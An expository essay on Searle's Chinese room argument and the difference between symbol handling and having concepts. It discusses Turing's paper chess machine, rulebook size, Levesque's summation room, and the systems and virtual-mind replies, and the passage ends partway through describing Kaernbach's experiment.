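# The Chinese room, metalanguages, and whether handling symbols can bring understanding of concepts beyond one's own

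## What it means to understand a symbol and to have a concept

A paper machine is a computer program that a person carries out by hand with pencil and paper. The English mathematician Alan Turing described the idea in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, and he wrote one such program to play chess. The person carrying it out doesn't need to know how to play. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, he need not even know that a game is going on, and a string such as "N–QB7" need mean nothing to him. He follows the instructions, writes down the resulting string and passes it under the door to a chess player, who reads it as a move, perhaps a good one.

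Philosophers disagree about who or what understands chess in a case like this. It might be the person, or the whole arrangement of person, instructions and notes, or the community of players whose notation it is, or nobody. The best-known version of the problem is from 1980. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, following English rules for handling Chinese characters that he could not read. Turing's version is older, and its operator knows less than Searle's does.

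### A chess program worked by hand

Turing wrote his chess program with a friend, David Champernowne. Friedel and Kasparov (2017) list its rules in *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*. A pawn counts 1 point, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. The operator then makes smaller adjustments for mobility and king safety. For mobility, he adds the square root of the number of moves a piece can make. For king safety, he imagines a queen on the king's square and subtracts the square root of the number of squares it could reach. He works through each candidate move, the replies to it and the answers to those replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best result.

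In 1952 Turing worked through these rules by hand in a game against a colleague, Alick Glennie, and lost in 29 moves. In 2004 the software company ChessBase set out to turn the rules into a program, which departed from Turing's recorded moves in ten places, beginning with move one. Turing had pushed the pawn in front of his king two squares, but his rules score a one-square push higher. The two-square push gains 0.4 points for the pawn's advance and loses 1.4 for the king's safety, for a total of -1.0, while the one-square push gains 0.2 and loses 1.0, for a total of -0.8.

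Mathias Feist, who programmed the ChessBase version, thinks that Turing never did the second sum. As a chess player, Turing would have known that the king is in no danger at the start, so he would have dropped the shorter push just because it earns less. Feist was guessing half a century after the game, but his guess fits the record. Turing's figure for the move he played is correct, and he marked it with an asterisk to show that every other move scored lower. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote his own version of the rules and got most of the same departures, so a mistake by ChessBase is unlikely to explain them.

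A clerk who had never heard of chess would have had no reason to skip the sum. He would have scored all twenty legal first moves and pushed the pawn one square. He could not work from Turing's rules as written, because they mention queens and kings. He needs a version that gives the same sums but refers only to marks on paper: find the row that begins with this mark, count the entries up to the first one already in use, look up the count in the list of square roots, subtract.

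A program is a finite list of instructions. Each instruction specifies which marks to write or erase and which instruction comes next, based on the marks now on the page and the operator's place in the list. No step requires judgement. A computer carries out the steps with electrical circuits, but a person can do them with a pencil, since they only require telling one mark from another, copying, erasing and keeping one's place. A person can therefore run any program, given enough paper and time. Some writers infer that a person could also understand anything, but that is a further claim. During the Second World War, Turing wrote programs in English for human "computers", clerical workers who helped to break German ciphers without needing to know what the programs were doing. The practical limit is speed. A modern computer scores every legal move in a chess position in under five milliseconds,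 according to Friedel and Kasparov, while Turing needed at least a quarter of an hour by hand.

### The concept the clerk lacks

Chess players use the word *zugzwang*, German for "compulsion to move", for a position in which a player has to move and every legal move makes their position worse. Suppose that White has a king and one pawn left, and Black has only a king. The pawn is two steps from the far edge of the board, where it would become a queen. White's king is beside the pawn, and Black's king is on the edge square in the pawn's path. White pushes the pawn one step. Black's king now has only one legal move, diagonally away from the edge. White's king can then take control of the edge square, which lets the pawn advance and become a queen. Black would draw if he could pass, but he loses because he has to move.

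The clerk now plays White, with a rulebook for searching five moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and Turing's values of 10 points for a queen and 1 for a pawn. The pawn push is the only first move that leads to a queen on the fifth move whatever Black does, so the clerk writes "P–QB7", as a strong player would. His rulebook contains neither the word "zugzwang" nor any instruction about compulsion. The closest it comes is that its table of Black's replies has no line for passing.

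In this debate, philosophers use "symbol" to mean a type of mark or sound that rules can identify by its shape alone. The "N" on one slip of paper and the "N" on the next are two marks of the same type. A concept is the part of a thought that a word such as "zugzwang" expresses, and it lets a person think about zugzwang. Having a concept means being able to apply it to new cases, draw inferences with it and explain its use. People can have a concept to different degrees. A beginner, for example, may recognize a zugzwang when a teacher points to one but never anticipate one.

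A person can have a concept without a symbol for it, or a symbol without the concept. In known records, the concept of zugzwang appears about a thousand years before the word. Early in the ninth century, someone composed a puzzle for shatranj, a forerunner of modern chess, that depends on the idea. German chess writers were using the word "zugzwang" by 1858, and its first known appearance in English dates from 1905.

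The clerk can have a symbol without the concept. Chess books mark a zugzwang with ⊙. Suppose his rulebook has him calculate the score Black would keep if White had to move again, and write ⊙ whenever every reply by Black would leave Black worse off than that. The instruction is written only in terms of boxes, columns and numbers, so he would mark zugzwangs correctly without knowing that there is a game.

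Understanding a symbol means knowing which concept it expresses, so a person can fail to understand it either because he lacks the concept or because he has the concept but doesn't know that the symbol expresses it. An English chess player of 1900 who came across the German word "zugzwang" already had the idea, and one sentence of translation would have connected the word to it. Translation would not help the clerk, because he lacks the concept. If someone told him that the dotted circle means zugzwang, he would have two symbols he does not understand. Searle's operator is more like the English player, since he presumably has most of the concepts that the Chinese sentences express and lacks only the Chinese.

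### Rules in one language about another

The syntax of a language is the form of its symbols and the rules for rearranging them. In the older chess notation that Turing used, a move consists of a letter for the piece, a dash and the name of a square, so "N–QB7" is well formed and "7–BQN" is not. The semantics of a language is what its symbols mean. "N" stands for a knight, and "QB7" for the seventh square of a particular column, counted from the writer's own side of the board. So "QB7" stands for one square when White writes it and another when Black does, and nobody could learn this from the shape of the characters. In Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the reply to a question about an endgame is "R-R8 mate". The clerk might take "mate" for the English word meaning "friend", but to a chess player it means that the king under attack has no escape and the game is over.

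Logicians call the language under discussion the object language, and the language used to discuss it, or to give rules for it, the metalanguage. For the clerk, chess notation is the object language and English the metalanguage. He must understand the English to follow the instructions, but he does not understand the notation. Searle's room has the same structure. He understands the English of the rules as well as any native speaker, but the Chinese is "meaningless squiggles" to him. Any language can fill either role. In a French grammar of English, English is the object language, and in an English grammar of English it is both object language and metalanguage. The logician Alfred Tarski made the limits of using one language in both roles precise in a theorem about truth.

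A metalanguage can express more than rules about shapes. Like the clerk's rulebook, a chess primer is a book in English about chess notation, but it also teaches its readers that "N" stands for the knight and how a knight moves. The clerk reads English as well as they do. He doesn't understand the notation because his book contains only its syntax, and a different book in English would teach him what the symbols mean. A concept that no English sentence could explain would be a much harder case than zugzwang, which English can explain.

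Philosophers also distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who writes that zugzwang decides many endgames uses the word to write about chess. Someone who writes that "zugzwang" has eight letters mentions the word, and the quotation marks signal the difference. The clerk can mention "N–QB7", for example by reporting that it begins with an "N", but he cannot use it to talk about a knight. It is harder to classify what he does when he pushes the slip under the door. The player outside moves a knight in response, so it looks as if somebody has used the string to make a move, yet the clerk had no move in mind.

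### Four achievements and how to test for them

In ordinary speech "he understands the symbol" can cover at least four different achievements, and the clerk has some of them.

He can recognise the symbol. We could test this by handing him slips in several people's handwriting and asking him to separate the dotted circles from the plain ones. He needs good eyesight and some practice to do this.

He can follow rules for the symbol, which we can test by giving him a new string and comparing what he writes with what the rulebook prescribes. Turing failed this test on the first move of his game with Glennie, and if Feist is right, he failed because he knew chess. So how well someone follows the rules doesn't measure how well they understand the subject, and knowing the subject can even make them worse at following the rules.

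The clerk can know that a sentence containing the symbol is true. Suppose a grandmaster he has every reason to trust shows him a slip that reads "Black is in zugzwang" and tells him that the sentence is true. We can test his knowledge by asking him whether it is true and how he knows. He can answer both questions, and his answer to the second is respectable, since people know a great deal on the word of experts. But his knowledge is about the sentence, which he can mention and cannot yet use with understanding. He could not say what would have to be different on the board for the sentence to be false.

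A test of whether the clerk has the concept must avoid the rulebook and the notation, or it will only test his rule-following again. An examiner could teach him a small game in plain English, played with counters on a strip of squares, in which each player must move a counter at every turn. The examiner could then set up a position in which every move loses a counter but passing would lose none, and ask whether the player whose turn it is would benefit from being allowed to pass, and why. Someone with the concept says yes, explains that the player loses a counter only because he has to move, and can set up another position of the same sort. However, the game is simple enough that a bright clerk might pick up the concept during the test, or he might already have learned it from draughts. In either case he would have the concept and still not know that the dotted circle on his slips expresses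 it.

Suppose the clerk starts without the concept of zugzwang and nobody teaches him any games. He works for years with the slips and the rulebook, and he may notice patterns, for instance that the slips often stop arriving soon after he writes a dotted circle. Can he gain the concept by doing this work, or will he only learn more about marks?

Something in the room other than the clerk may already have the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether the chess player in such a case is the whole system, meaning the clerk together with the manuals and the paper he works on. It then supposes that he memorises the program and does all the work in his head, so the system no longer includes any manuals or paper. The question is then whether something other than the clerk can have a concept he lacks, even when all its parts are inside him.

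## The Chinese room argument and the size of its rulebook

Searle devised his room in response to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people say no, although this isn't stated in the story. If the man is delighted with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, most people say yes. Schank's programs gave the same answers by using a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants, to fill in what a story left out.

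Searle had no objection to using such programs as tools for studying the mind, an approach he called "weak AI". He argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the stories, and that its program explains how people understand them. Schank made such claims in 1978, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wavered over whether the computer or the program did the understanding. By 2015 he was saying that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

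### The room and the two arguments

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions and the rules the program. He knows none of this. He follows the rules, which pick out characters by their shapes, and hands back other characters, which the people outside read as answers. They also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those in the ordinary way. Searle then supposes that the programmers get so good at writing rules, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's.

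The English stories serve as a control. The same man in the same room answers equally well in both languages, but he knows what the English word "hamburger" means, while in Chinese he knows only which squiggle to write after which. So his understanding can't consist in the quality of his answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia condenses this into a short argument, which it calls the narrow one:

1. If strong AI is true, then there is a program for conversing in Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
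2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The word "anything" is important in the opening premise, which states what strong AI claims. Strong AI holds that understanding depends on the program, whatever hardware runs it, so its supporters can't make an exception when a man runs it. To refute this claim, Searle therefore needs only one case of something that runs the program without understanding.

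Searle's own case rests on two assumptions. The first is that he could run the program. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any list of simple steps, but some philosophers, including Mark Sprevak, deny that every system can run every program. The second is that he would know if he understood. Searle writes that it seems to him "quite obvious" that he would not understand a word, but the philosopher Larry Hauser objects that a person might understand something without being aware of it. Hauser is right that Searle's inference isn't conclusive. But without the rulebook, Searle couldn't order a hamburger from a Chinese menu, and it is hard to see what his unconscious understanding would amount to. A more common objection is that the whole system, or a mind that the running program creates, would understand even though Searle would not.

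In 1984 Searle published a broader argument, which is about programs and minds in general and does not mention a room:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics and does not suffice for it.
4. So no program is a mind, or suffices for one, by itself.

The claim that programs are formal follows from what a program is, since each step depends on which marks are on the page and not on what they mean. The claim that minds have contents rests on everyday experience. Someone who wants a hamburger, for example, has a desire about hamburgers. The claim that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics is the controversial one. Searle supports it with the Chinese room itself and with the practice of logicians, who invent a formal language by listing its symbols and the rules for rearranging them, and then have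 to specify separately what the symbols stand for.

Several critics reply that a computer running a program is a physical device with causes and effects, not a logician's language. Daniel Dennett points out that a program on a shelf can't even add. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody shows that the broad argument, as it stands, applies only to programs that nobody is running.

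Searle has to return to the room to cover running programs. There, a man runs the program and still understands no Chinese. Searle adds that the same program could run on silicon, a man or water pipes. If one of these understood Chinese because of its physical make-up and another did not, the program would not explain the difference. This reply is reasonable, but it means the broad argument is no stronger than the thought experiment behind it.

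The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz used a similar thought experiment in his *Monadology* of 1714. He imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing against one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception can't belong to a machine. His visitor only looks around, whereas Searle's operator does the machine's work himself and can report what it is like. Both philosophers infer what the whole lacks from what someone finds among its parts.

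### Instructions in English about marks in Chinese

English is the metalanguage in Searle's room, and the rulebook uses it only to mention Chinese characters. A rule might require the operator to copy the third character on page 90 if a particular character comes directly after another.

Searle has to restrict what the book contains, because a book in English could also explain Chinese. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque describes a book whose reader translates each message into English with a dictionary and a grammar, thinks of a reply and translates it back. Anyone who memorised this book would learn Chinese as a second language, which would defeat the purpose of the thought experiment. The book would be useless to a computer, because it explains the Chinese word for "dog" with the English word and relies on the reader to know what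 a dog is. Levesque says AI needs a book for Chinese as a first language.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden objected that even a rulebook without translations requires some understanding, because Searle has to read English to follow it. She thought the same held for machines. In a passage quoted in *Problem Set 04*, a philosophy course handout from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, she writes that running a program "does involve understanding", at least of the rulebook. She argues that programs are not pure syntax, since an instruction to copy a mark makes the machine copy a mark. For Boden, this link between an instruction and its effect gives the program a "toehold in semantics", where the meaning lies in what the instruction brings about rather than in any object it names.

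Searle's 1980 paper contains material for an answer. The operator knew English before he entered the room. Searle says he put a man there because a man really does understand things, so anyone could see that the program adds nothing to what the man understands. A computer does not understand even English. Searle compares it to an automatic door, which people say "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell, and says this is not the sense in which he understands English.

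In *Weak Strong AI*, Ron Chrisley defends Boden with a weaker claim than the one Searle attacked. Chrisley holds that a computer can achieve some kinds of understanding just by running a program, such as the understanding needed to recognise symbols. If he is right, Searle was wrong to say that a computer's understanding is "zero". But a machine could understand "copy the third character" as well as any clerk without knowing what a hamburger is. Boden's objection therefore damages Searle's claim about computers in general but does little to weaken his claim about Chinese.

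### A rulebook that is only a table

Searle says little about what the book contains, and readers tend to picture something like a phrasebook, with questions on the left and answers on the right. We can work out how large such a book would have to be.

If the people outside can use 20,000 different characters and each message is 100 characters long, there are 20,000^100, or about 10^430, possible messages. The book needs an entry for each one. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, though more usual estimates are nearer 10^80.

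Most of these messages would be nonsense and could be left out of the book. Even if only ten characters could sensibly come next at each point in a message, though, there would still be 10^100 messages. The table must also account for the conversation so far, or the room could not answer "What did I just ask you?" For a second message, the full table needs an entry for every pair of messages, or about 10^860 entries. Each further message multiplies that number by 10^430.

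The philosopher Ned Block used such a table in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined programmers who write out every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time, composing one side's lines as his imagined Aunt Bertha might have spoken them. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the present one and prints Aunt Bertha's next line. It would pass any test of conversation within the time limit, but Block thought it obvious that all the intelligence on display would belong to the programmers and none to the machine.

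Block's machine and Searle's room support different conclusions. The machine is a counterexample to the idea that intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence, since what goes on inside matters too. Someone who accepts this can still believe that a program with the right inner workings would understand, and Block defended the view that the system in Searle's room might understand. Searle needs the stronger conclusion that no set of operations on symbols would be enough for understanding on its own.

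Some critics have treated Searle's rulebook as a lookup table. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind? (2021)* calls the Chinese room "an impossible scenario" because the table would grow exponentially with the length of the questions. A table would, but Searle did not say that his book was one. Schank's programs, which were his model, worked out their answers from a script. Searle also says that the operator can have "any formal program you like", which includes programs far more compact than a table. So the size of the table shows only that it is wrong to picture the rulebook as a phrasebook. Anyone who finds the argument convincing because of that picture has reason to check whether it is still convincing with a more realistic book.

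### A book that teaches its reader to add

Levesque argues that anyone using a rulebook small enough to exist would learn the skill the rules are meant to imitate. Nobody knows what a rulebook for Chinese would look like, so he makes his case with arithmetic.

A person who can't add sits in a "Summation Room". People outside pass him a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to pass back the sum. In one version he has a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. He turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and continues until he reaches an entry with the answer. Levesque agrees with Searle that this man isn't adding. But the book has 10^200 entries, so every atom in the universe would have to store 10^100 of them.

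In the other version, the man has a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table, with a two-digit entry for every pair of digits, and a few procedures for using it. To combine 7 with 185, he looks up 7 and 5 and finds 12, so he writes down the 2 and keeps the 1. He looks up 1 and 8, finds 09, and writes the 9 to the left of the 2. He looks up the remaining 0 and 1, finds 01, and writes the 1 in front, which gives 192. He follows further instructions to do this for all twenty digits in the right-hand column, carry what is left over to the next column, and continue to the left. He consults the table 600 times for the whole list. Levesque claims that someone who memorised this pamphlet would have learned to add, and most people would agree, because they learned to add at school in much the same way.

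Levesque also imagines a case in between, a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. It would hold 10^20 answers, which he put at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. In Levesque's view, a man who used it to work through the list of twenty numbers would still be adding, just with very large "digits". But if his only task were to sum two ten-digit numbers, and he looked up each answer in one step, he would not know how to add. The deciding factor is whether the method extends easily to longer lists. The pamphlet needs perhaps one more page to handle lists of any length, but the giant book can't be extended at all.

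Levesque concludes from this that nobody could produce sums of this size without adding. A conversation in Chinese is far more complicated than a sum, so he thinks it even less plausible that someone could hold one without knowing Chinese. He says Searle now has to explain, at least, why Chinese should be easier to fake than arithmetic.

The weak point in Levesque's argument is what he means by knowing how to add. He concedes that the man with the pamphlet might not realise he is adding. The man might never have heard of addition, and the pamphlet could use unfamiliar marks in place of digits. Levesque compares him to Bob, who speaks French but doesn't know that it is Alice's first language. So Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language without knowing that he does.

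But Bob understands French and lacks only a fact about Alice. The man with the disguised pamphlet doesn't know that his marks stand for numbers, so he couldn't use them to work out how many apples there are in two baskets. Other people can use his skill to add, but he lacks the concept of a sum. Searle could accept everything Levesque says about the pamphlet and cite the man as another example of someone who produces right answers without understanding them. Levesque's argument works better against the suspicion that the operator relies on a simple trick, because a rulebook of any realistic size has to make the operator break the message into parts and process them systematically.

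### Efficient programs and what they must contain

Levesque's two books also illustrate a distinction from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a task requires. Each additional number on the list multiplies the number of entries in the giant table by ten billion, which is exponential growth. With the pamphlet, it adds only about 30 more consultations of the small table. This growth is polynomial, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists treat the gap between polynomial and exponential growth as the rough boundary between feasible and impractical methods.

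In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that people decide someone else is conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, for which he sets a generous upper limit of 10^20 bits. A table of every possible conversation up to that length would not fit into the observable universe, but it would be finite, so a program that passes the Turing test exists in the mathematical sense. Aaronson concludes that nobody can call such a program flatly impossible. A sceptic can follow Searle and say that passing the test isn't enough for a mind, or conjecture that any program able to pass would need an astronomical amount of time or memory. Aaronson sees little hope of proving that conjecture in the foreseeable future.

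Aaronson also reports a reply to Searle that earlier writers had based on the same distinction. A giant table would not understand its answers, but such a table is a fiction. If a compact, fast program held good conversations, the natural explanation for how it did so with so little space and time would be that it contains representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason, the sorts of things people expect to find in a mind.

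This is a better argument than the complaint that the room is impossible, because it is about the kind of program Searle needs. But it oddly implies that if a table and a compact program gave exactly the same answers to every message, the program would have a mind and the table would not, because the program is efficient. Aaronson finds the idea "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to commit to it. He instead uses complexity to answer the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that no computer could match what human mathematicians do.

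Searle would also question the word "representations". When an engineer says that part of a program represents hamburgers, she may mean only that it plays a certain role in producing answers about them. Searle holds that the part is about hamburgers only in the minds of the people who write and use the program. The program's efficiency is evidence of rich internal organisation. The Chinese room was meant to settle whether this organisation amounts to having concepts, so neither side can assume the answer.

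### One word by hand

In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the whole argument on the grounds that a program that could converse in Chinese was close to science fiction. Language models now do this, so the rulebook exists. A language model is a program that produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. It turns the text so far into numbers, combines them by multiplication and addition with a very large collection of stored numbers, called parameters, and uses the result to choose what comes next. The rulebook is therefore a large calculation rather than a lookup table or a short list of rules.

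Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each word takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. That makes 200 billion operations per word. A person doing one operation per second, without sleeping, would need a little over 6,300 years to produce one word.

These assumptions are rough, and most of them underestimate the time required. Few people can multiply two numbers of several digits in a second, and at ten seconds per operation the word would take 63,000 years. The operator would also have to put every word of the question through the same calculation before beginning his answer. Even at one operation per second, a twenty-word question would take about 127,000 years. Many large models, however, use only some of their parameters for each word, which would shorten the work.

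The size of the book is less of a problem. With 500 numbers to a page and 500 pages to a volume, the parameters would fill 400,000 volumes, which people could print and shelve, unlike a table with 10^430 entries. Such a rulebook is a difficulty for Levesque's argument that any rulebook small enough to exist would teach its reader the skill. A person who worked through these volumes would practise a great deal of multiplication, but it is hard to see how he would learn any Chinese, unless producing the answers already counts as knowing the language.

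### What slowness does to the argument

Several philosophers think the room's slowness misleads people. Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complicated it is. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and says that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia supports him by arguing that if extraterrestrials who think a thousand times faster than people arrived tomorrow, that would not show that people don't understand their own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding, even if speed is essential to intelligence.

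In 1990, Paul and Patricia Churchland made a more careful point about intuition by imagining a man in a dark room who waves a magnet to test the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The magnet produces waves, but he can't move it fast enough to make visible light. He would be wrong to conclude from the darkness that the theory is false. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Searle makes the same mistake by slowing a computation down until it no longer looks like understanding, then inferring that the fast version isn't understanding either.

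The comparison shows that an intuition about a slow process can be wrong about a fast one, but not that this intuition is wrong. Physicists can explain why waves of a higher frequency are visible, but nobody has a comparable theory of why symbol handling should turn into understanding when it speeds up. On Searle's view, speed and size can't matter even in principle, because formal operations have no power except to bring about the next step of the program. If no step contributes any understanding of Chinese, he sees no reason why adding more steps and running them faster should produce it.

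This reply assumes that understanding could not arise from organising many steps that each involve no understanding. Searle encourages that assumption by describing a small room in which one man sees everything that happens. In the full-sized room, the man would hardly see any Chinese, because the characters are turned into numbers at the start of the calculation and back into characters at the end, with thousands of years of arithmetic in between. It is therefore even more plausible that he would not understand Chinese, but his ignorance is also weaker evidence about the rest of the room. In a working life of fifty years, he would complete less than one per cent of the calculation for a single word, and he would never learn what the word was.

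## Whether the operator or the whole system understands

Most of Searle's critics agree with him that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, although Hauser and Levesque doubt this. Most critics object instead to his conclusion that nothing in the room understands Chinese. According to the systems reply, the man is like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese, including the rulebook, the stored characters and his working notes as well as the man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes this as the complaint that Searle makes his readers look at the wrong agent. Critics who take this line can't also claim that a person would understand any subject at all just by running the right program, because they have granted that the man runs the program and still doesn't understand Chinese.

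### A man who memorises the rulebook

Searle replies by imagining that the man has the whole system inside him. The man memorises the rules and the stored characters, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. He still doesn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is now "just a part of him". He adds that he is embarrassed to give even this answer, because he finds it incredible that a man and "some bits of paper" could together understand what the man alone does not.

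Searle's phrase "bits of paper" makes the systems reply sound sillier than it is. Written out on paper, a large language model would fill a library. Searle imagines a man who memorises the whole system and works outdoors, but for a system that size he would need a memory unlike anyone's, so it is hard to be confident about what would or wouldn't go on in his head.

Some supporters of the systems reply told Searle that the memorising man would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle answers that the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle-squoggle" comes after "squiggle-squiggle". But this describes what the man knows as he follows the rules, and Searle's critics had already granted that the man knows nothing more. Searle also says that their only reason to believe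 that a second subsystem understands Chinese is that it gives correct answers, and that he designed the room to show that correct answers aren't enough. Each side accuses the other of assuming what it has to prove.

Searle also objects that an engineer could describe digestion as information processing, with food as the input and a program in between. If an input, an output and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach, heart and liver would all understand things. He expects his critics to say that the Chinese system handles information and the stomach handles food, and he replies that the symbols are information only to the people who interpret them. This is less persuasive, because people outside the room need only know Chinese to read its answers, while someone who wanted to read a stomach's output as answers to questions about hamburgers would have to make up the answers.

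### Whether a part can do what the whole person cannot

One can reject Searle's inference without believing that the system understands. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland compares it with another inference: Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, so the company that employs him has never sold pyjamas to Korea. The company may never have done so, but this doesn't follow from the fact about Bill. Copeland thinks that Schank's program in fact understood nothing, but he argues that the man's ignorance doesn't show this.

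The memorised version is a better argument, because Searle can add that the system is inside the man. Copeland sets out what he needs:

1. The man does not understand Chinese.
2. The system is part of the man.
3. If the man does not understand Chinese, then no part of him does.
4. So the system does not understand Chinese.

The conclusion follows, but Searle never argues for the claim about parts. Copeland thinks it rests on the general principle that no part of a person can do what the person can't, and he offers a counterexample in which part of a man can prove theorems that the man can't. Researchers kidnap the man and install a program on a small area of his brain. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the branch of logic that deals with statements about the past and future. Wires carry formulas into that area and carry the proofs out to a screen, where the man looks at them without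 understanding them.

Searle could insist that the man does prove the theorems, since part of him does. But the man would sincerely deny it, so Searle would have to dismiss his denial. Searle would then also have to dismiss the other man's denial that he understands Chinese, and Searle's whole argument depends on that denial.

The example refutes the general principle, but Searle only needs a narrower one about understanding. A program can prove theorems without understanding them, so a defender of Searle could say that parts of a person can calculate things the person can't, but can't understand things the person doesn't. Copeland thinks this restriction is unpromising, and notes that Searle is happy to say that his own brain understands English. Searle therefore accepts that a part of a person can understand something, but that doesn't show that a part could understand something the person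 doesn't, and nobody has an uncontroversial case of that. In a 2002 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Copeland gives the more ordinary example of people who catch cricket balls because parts of their brains solve equations they couldn't solve on paper, but this too is calculation. Copeland has found a gap in Searle's argument, though Searle might still be able to fill it.

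In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009), Shaffer agrees with Searle that the usual versions of the systems reply assume their conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he defends a more modest version, which requires only that understanding could arise from complex symbol handling in some possible world. This would refute any claim that programs can never be enough for understanding. But Searle denies this possibility, so Shaffer needs a reason to believe in it that doesn't already assume Searle is wrong.

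### Minds that a running program might create

In 1980 Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested a different answer to Searle, now called the virtual mind reply. On this view, a running program might create a mind that is neither the man nor the system. A games console can run one character who is clever and speaks only Chinese and another who is stupid and speaks only English. The console is neither clever nor stupid, and it would be a mistake to ask which language it speaks.

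The philosopher David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the room, developed this reply by considering personal questions. Searle took his questions from Schank's restaurant stories, but a visitor might also ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would have nothing to do with Searle's height or his breakfast. If anyone understands these questions, Cole argues, it is someone whose memories and beliefs differ from Searle's and come from the program and its stored data.

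Cole then imagines a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. Whoever answers in Chinese remembers one life and denies knowing any Korean, while whoever answers in Korean remembers another life and denies knowing any Chinese. If there is a mind behind each set of answers, there must be two minds, because one understands Korean and the other doesn't. But there is only one man and one system, so neither mind can be the man or the system.

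This argument shows whose minds they would be if they existed, but it gives little reason to believe that they do. A novelist can write letters from two characters who don't know each other's languages, and nobody thinks she has created two minds. The comparison is imperfect because the novelist understands both languages and the man in the room understands neither. A sceptic who credits the letters to the novelist has to credit the room's answers to someone else, perhaps the programmers.

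If Cole is right about whose mind it would be, the man's ignorance is irrelevant. John Haugeland argues that when Searle memorises the program, he consciously carries out the operations that are supposed to produce another mind, but has no reason to expect to share that mind's understanding. David Chalmers calls the operator a "demon" who only keeps the process going, and suggests there could be two mental systems in the same physical space. Tim Maudlin says Searle has done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities". Cole and Ned Block both compare the memorising man to someone with multiple personalities.

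Cole also reverses Searle's thought experiment. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing, such as receiving chemicals from its neighbours and squirting some back. The neurons would find it absurd that this could add up to somebody who understands English, and they would be wrong. So something can help produce a mind without knowing it. This is a good reason to distrust the operator's point of view. However, Cole knows that his neurons produce a mind because he has one, and nobody has that sort of knowledge about the room.

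Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, recalls that he at first thought the systems reply was right. He later concluded that Searle's argument defeats it, and he dismissed virtual minds as a desperate resort to metaphysics. For Harnad, understanding is bound up with conscious feeling, which he thinks needs sensory connections to the world. The physicist Roger Penrose, writing in 2002, imagined a room the size of India, with its inhabitants doing the processing. He found it very implausible that running a program could produce a "disembodied 'understanding'" that has no effect on the consciousness of the people who carry it out. Neither has shown that a second mind is impossible, but their objections make clear that a supporter of virtual minds has to accept that a man doing sums in his head could bring a person into existence without noticing.

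The man's report therefore can't settle whether anything besides him understands, even when he has memorised everything. Asking the system in Chinese wouldn't settle it either, because, as Copeland points out, it would naturally say that it understands. Some of Searle's critics would accept that answer, just as they accept other people's conversation as evidence of understanding. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, holds that a system that seems able to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". The answer would not persuade Searle, because the man could write "I understand Chinese" in Chinese characters without knowing what he had written.

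### Kaernbach's experiment

In 2005 the psychologist Christian Kaernbach looked for another kind of evidence, in how quickly people respond. He had volunteers learn the rules of a finite field, a limited set of numbers that can be added and multiplied without leaving the set. An example is arithmetic on a clock marked 0 to 4, where 3 + 4 makes 2 because the count goes back to 0 after 4. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so a volunteer might learn that D and E give C without knowing that this was addition. The volunteers worked first from a table and later without it, like Searle's man when he leaves the room.

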